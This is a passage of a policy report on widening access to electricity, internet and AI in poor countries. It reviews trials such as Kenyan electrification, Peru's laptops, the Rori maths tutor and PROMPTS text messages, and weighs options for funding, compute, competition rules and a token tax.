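| Free | about 96% |
| $171 | about 24% |
| $284 | about 7% |
| $398 | about 1% |

Lee and colleagues estimate from these figures that the average household valued a connection at $147. Building one cost $1,226 on average, and would have cost about $739 if everyone in a community had connected at once, which is still about five times what households thought a connection was worth.

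Surveys about 16 and 32 months after connection found no meaningful effect on income, health or children's test scores. Newly connected households used very little power. Each got one light socket and two outlets, and most were farmers with hardly anything to plug in. American dairy farmers, by contrast, could buy milking machines, and the REA's supporters could list over 200 uses for electricity on a farm.

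The experiment probably understates what households would pay, because few could raise $171 in eight weeks, connections took seven months on average, and the supply was unreliable. On the REA's loan terms, a $739 connection would cost $3.50 a month, less than the $5.55 these households spent on kerosene and other fuels. But they would also have to pay for power and appliances, and a lack of credit doesn't explain why people who got a free connection gained so little from it. Larger gains may take longer than 32 months, as they did in factories.

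Connecting the 666 million people without electricity would cost about $98 billion, assuming they live in households of five and each household costs as little as $739 to connect. The true cost would be much higher, because many live far from any transformer and the estimate excludes building power stations.

### Telephone levies and school laptops

Many governments use a universal service fund to pay for telephone and internet service where it loses money. Telecoms companies pay a small percentage of their revenue into the fund, which subsidises service in places they would otherwise leave out. Chile ran one of the best in the 1990s. It awarded each group of villages to the company that would install payphones for the smallest subsidy, and a little over $20 million brought service to about 6,000 places with more than 2 million people.

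Many other funds hardly spent anything. In 2013 GSMA, the mobile operators' association, looked at 64 of them and found that more than a third had never paid out any money. About $11 billion was unspent. GSMA's members pay these levies and want them lowered, but the Alliance for Affordable Internet, which campaigns for cheaper access, later found over $400 million unspent in African funds.

A well-run fund would now need a different target, because nearly nine in ten people who are offline already live within reach of a signal. Many of them need a phone. GSMA estimates that cutting the price of a phone to $20 would make one affordable for about 2.2 billion people. Bringing a $54 phone down to that price for all of them would cost about $75 billion, and more since memory chips became expensive.

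Even a fund that connects people may not help them much. From 1998 the American fund paid for internet connections in schools. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan found that by 2000 it had raised the number of connected classrooms in California by about two thirds, but they found no measurable effect on test scores.

Peru was the largest customer of One Laptop per Child, a charity whose cheap, sturdy laptops went to schoolchildren in over 40 countries, according to VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child*. Peru's government spent roughly $225 million on about 850,000 laptops for children. In a randomised trial in rural primary schools, pupils with laptops did no better in school after 15 months.

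The benefits could still have come later. *Laptops in the long run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed 531 rural schools for ten years and found that pupils from schools with laptops were no more likely to finish school or go to university. There was some evidence that they moved up through the grades more slowly, though they did get better at using computers. Their teachers had received some training, but used the laptops little in class and were no better with technology than other teachers.

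Children who can use a computer may benefit at work in ways that school records don't show. But as a way to improve schooling, the programme supplied only computers, the most visible thing missing, and not the lessons children also needed.

### Adopting and adapting AI

The World Bank advises developing countries to "adopt, adapt, then advance", which means using existing AI tools, then fitting them to local languages and conditions, and only later, if ever, building frontier models. It expects the largest gains to come from adapting. More than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so.

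Much of the Bank's case rests on what it calls small AI, tools that work where power, connections and devices are scarce. Some of these tools run on a small model. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters, or internal values. In 2024, the smallest had 3.8 billion, few enough to run on a good phone without a connection. Other tools let people use a large model in a distant data centre by text message or ordinary phone call.

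Nuru, a phone app that works offline, diagnoses cassava diseases from a photo of a leaf. It was more accurate than the agricultural officers who advise farmers. Cough Against TB, built by the Indian non-profit Wadhwani AI, analyses the sound of a cough and flagged nine in ten people who had tuberculosis. Its value also depends on how many healthy people it flags for testing, since a tool that flagged everybody would catch every case.

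Accuracy doesn't show whether anyone ends up better off. The World Bank reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care. But its two best-known examples of small AI, a maths tutor in Ghana and a text service for pregnant women in Kenya, have been tested in trials.

### A maths tutor in Ghana

Rori teaches maths over WhatsApp through more than 500 short lessons. Pupils who get stuck receive a hint and then a worked answer, and language models interpret what they type. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (*Effective and Scalable Math Support*, 2024) tested Rori in 11 schools belonging to Rising Academies, the school network that created it. Pupils in five randomly chosen schools used it for two half-hour sessions a week during study periods. Everyone sat the same 35-question test in February and August 2023.

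| | February | August | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils with Rori | 20.3 | 25.4 | 5.1 |
| Other pupils | 20.2 | 22.3 | 2.1 |

Three extra correct answers equal 0.36 standard deviations, a large effect for a school programme. Henkel and colleagues compare it to an extra year of learning because it was larger than the other pupils' gain from ordinary lessons over the same months. The comparison also reflects how little those lessons taught. The World Bank quotes the running cost, about $5 a pupil, alongside the result.

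There are good reasons to expect smaller gains elsewhere. About 30% of pupils in the Rori schools missed the second test, against 20% in the others, and those who missed it had started with lower scores. If they would also have gained the least, the comparison overstates Rori's effect. The trial covered only eleven schools, and the calculation treats 477 pupils as though each had been assigned separately, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Pupils with Rori also got an hour of organised maths practice a week, and the trial can't show how much they would have gained by spending that hour on worksheets.

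The World Bank describes Rori as running on basic phones by text message, but Rori uses WhatsApp, which needs a phone that can go online. In the trial, pupils used one at school, with a teacher to fix technical problems. That is still far cheaper than giving every child a laptop, and pupils had a specific task to do on the phone.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) describes a newer trial of a more capable AI tutor in five British schools. Human tutors checked every message that the AI drafted for 165 pupils, and sent 76.4% of the drafts with at most a character or two changed. The pupils did at least as well as those who chatted with a human tutor. But the trial doesn't show what the AI would do without these checks, which a school in Ghana can't afford.

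### Text messages for Kenyan mothers

PROMPTS, a free text-message service run by the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health, reminds women of appointments and answers their questions during pregnancy and after birth. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) followed 6,139 women from 40 clinics and hospitals. Staff offered the service at half of the sites, chosen at random, and about 85% of the women there signed up.

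Those women knew more, prepared better for birth and went to more routine check-ups. They took better care of their newborns and reported more thorough care for themselves after the birth. Each gain was between 0.06 and 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. They were not clearly more likely to seek help when they had a danger sign such as heavy bleeding, which is when advice matters most. The women reported all of this themselves, and the trial was too small to detect any effect on deaths or illness.

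The AI's share of these gains is unclear. Vatsa and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2022, before ChatGPT's launch. At the time, software sorted incoming questions by topic and urgency, sent standard guidance in about 86% of cases and passed the rest to a person. The World Bank says the service now uses answers from a language model adapted to Swahili and has more than 3 million women enrolled. Nobody has run a trial of that version on this scale. A modest effect on 3 million women at almost no cost per message is still a good result, and health ministries can expand such a service without permission from anyone abroad.

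### What wider access would cost

Other proposals aim to increase the supply of AI or lower its price. They differ widely in cost and in who would have to agree to them.

| Proposal | Rough cost | Who would have to agree | Barrier it lowers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small AI tools | A few dollars a user each year | The ministry that pays after the pilot | Too few teachers and health workers | Phones, literacy, poor local fit |
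| Public compute | $1.2 billion over five years in India | The national government and chip exporters | Cost of building and adapting models | Phones, power, skills |
| Shared language data | About $120,000 a language | Funders and the people who record it | Weak local languages | Everything else |
| Subsidised subscriptions | $11 billion a year for low-income countries | Donors and an AI company | Price | People offline, dependence on one seller |
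| Competition rules | Lawyers and regulators' time | Mainly America, China and the European Union | Markups and refusals to supply | Poverty, missing infrastructure |
| Global AI fund | $3 billion | Donor governments and companies | Lack of public money | Depends on how countries spend it |

India has gone further than any other developing country in providing public computing power. Its national AI programme makes more than 38,000 chips available to start-ups and researchers at about 65 rupees, or 75 cents, an hour, less than a third of the usual commercial price. One start-up, Sarvam, used chips from the programme to train models for Indian languages from scratch. India's stock of chips is about 2% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Brazil or Indonesia could copy the scheme, but the American rule that took effect in November 2026 requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced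 chips to local buyers in either country. A country of 10 million people probably has too few developers to keep its own chips in use, and would do better to rent.

Language data is far cheaper. With $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation, the African Next Voices project recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 African languages, or about 500 hours and $120,000 per language, and made the recordings available to developers. The World Bank argues that companies won't fund such recordings because the people who would benefit can't pay enough for the result. Open-weight models make the data more valuable, since a university in Lagos can use the recordings to adapt one.

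Better data alone won't close much of the gap. In Microsoft's comparison, the effect of language was about 2 percentage points, so models that handled every language well might raise AI use in the affected countries from about 10% to 12%. That would still be very good value at $120,000 a language.

The $11 billion for subscriptions is the price of OpenAI's cheaper plan in India, about $54 a year, multiplied by the roughly 208 million people online in low-income countries. A donor buying that many would surely pay less. But the other 440 million people in those countries are offline and would get nothing. Most of those online can already use a free chatbot, so the subsidy would mainly buy them a better one.

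Estonia's scheme is narrower. Since 2025 it has given upper secondary pupils AI accounts through their schools and trained their teachers to use them. Training was the weakest part of Peru's scheme. But Estonia is a rich country where nearly every pupil has a device, so its experience will be a poor guide to what would happen in Malawi.

### Competition rules

In the earlier example of two monopolies in a chain, removing one would have doubled the number of buyers. Breaking a monopoly costs a government almost nothing compared with subsidising its customers. But Kenya's regulator can't make Nvidia cut its prices or TSMC build another factory. The authorities with power over chip and cloud companies are in the countries where those companies earn most of their money. From January 2027, for example, the European Union will ban cloud companies from charging customers to move to a competitor.

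Poorer countries have more influence over the services people use to reach AI. Brazil's competition authority acted against Meta's ban on rival chatbots in WhatsApp in January 2026, soon after Italy's did. Brazil has well over 100 million WhatsApp users, which gives Meta a strong reason to listen. A country with 5 million users would probably have to act with its neighbours.

### Promises in New Delhi and at the UN

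In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the main series of global AI summits to be held in a developing country. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in favour of spreading AI's benefits more widely. It came with a charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, and several leading AI companies promised to test their models in more languages and share data on how people use them. All of these commitments are voluntary, and nobody promised a specific amount of money or compute, so in a few years there will be no way to tell whether a country has kept its commitments.

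At the summit in New Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build skills, data and affordable computing power. The five largest American data centre companies planned to invest that much every day and a half in 2026. In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by China on building AI capacity in poorer countries, and no country opposed it. Governments find it easy to support such a goal without paying for it. The American delegation at the summit rejected global governance of AI.

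HIV treatment reached millions of Africans once large donors paid for it and competition had cut the price of the drugs. AI prices are also falling, but large donors are not yet paying to extend access. An initial $3 billion in donor funding for AI would be a fifth of the initial funding for the American HIV programme.

### Taxing AI use

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a source of money that doesn't depend on donors. A government would charge a percentage tax on the price of the tokens that an AI model processes, and collect it in the customer's country, even if the data centre is elsewhere. Only final consumers would pay, not businesses that use AI to make something else. Cloud companies would check the number of tokens, because AI companies could otherwise under-report it.

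Taxing AI use where it happens benefits countries that host no AI companies, because they collect little from companies that book their profits elsewhere. But most of the money would go to the countries that use AI most. If each of the million or so ChatGPT users in low-income countries in 2025 had paid $54 a year, a 10% tax would have raised about $6 million for all those countries combined. The same tax on 50 million people elsewhere paying $240 a year would raise $1.2 billion. The tax would help poor countries much only if rich countries gave them some of the revenue.

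France set a precedent for that in 2006, when it put a small tax on air tickets, starting at €1 for an economy flight within Europe, and sent most of the money to Unitaid, an agency that pays for treatment of HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. The tax raised well over €100 million a year, but only about ten countries ever joined in.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the countries with the biggest AI companies could block such a tax. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. They also suggest separate rates for different languages, since a flat rate could charge more to people whose language needs more tokens. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers would be hard to tax at all. And if a poor country is trying to get more people to use AI, a tax that raises the price by 10% works against that goal.

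### Would wider access be dangerous?

Making capable AI available to more people also makes it available to more criminals. The World Bank warns that developing countries are more exposed to AI-assisted fraud and hacking because they have older computer systems and fewer people who can detect an attack. This risk is a serious objection to giving everyone the most capable models, which companies are already holding back for similar reasons.

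The risk of misuse is a much weaker objection to most of the proposals here. A leaf-disease app can't write malicious software. Someone with a subsidised subscription still faces the company's filters, and the company can close the account. Open-weight models are harder to control because nobody can recall them, but refusing poor countries money to adapt models that are already public would not stop attackers from downloading them.

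Security is also a reason to widen some kinds of access. When a company gives selected defenders early access to a model that finds software flaws, it could include central banks and national cybersecurity teams in Africa and South Asia. The company would have to agree and might want its government's approval. Even with access, these institutions would still have too few engineers to fix the flaws the model finds.

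### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

A year of Rori costs about as much as buying and delivering one insecticide-treated bed net, and bed nets are among the cheapest known ways to save a child's life. Poor countries can also improve schooling without AI. Henkel and colleagues cite trials of Teaching at the Right Level, in which schools group children by what they already know instead of by age. One estimate put the gain at 0.28 standard deviations, not far below Rori's, though the program takes more teacher training. An AI tutor has to do better than options like these, but most trials compare it with no intervention.

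Lee and colleagues' results make the objection harder to dismiss, because they apply to electricity, which AI needs and nearly everyone thinks is worth having. A household that values a connection at $147 would rather receive the $739 cost of connecting it as cash. Defenders of the spending can answer that neighbours share the light and the phone charger, and that children's gains come too late for a survey to measure. Some things also have no private buyer. For example, no household can pay for a set of Hausa recordings, though one set serves every Hausa speaker.

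The objection is strongest against computing power bought for prestige. A thousand H100 chips cost about $30 million, not counting the building or electricity, and will be out of date within a few years. The same money would employ 15,000 teachers for a year at $2,000 each. Renting a thousand H100s for a month costs about $1.8 million, so a ministry that doesn't yet know how many people would use its AI service can rent chips to find out before buying any.
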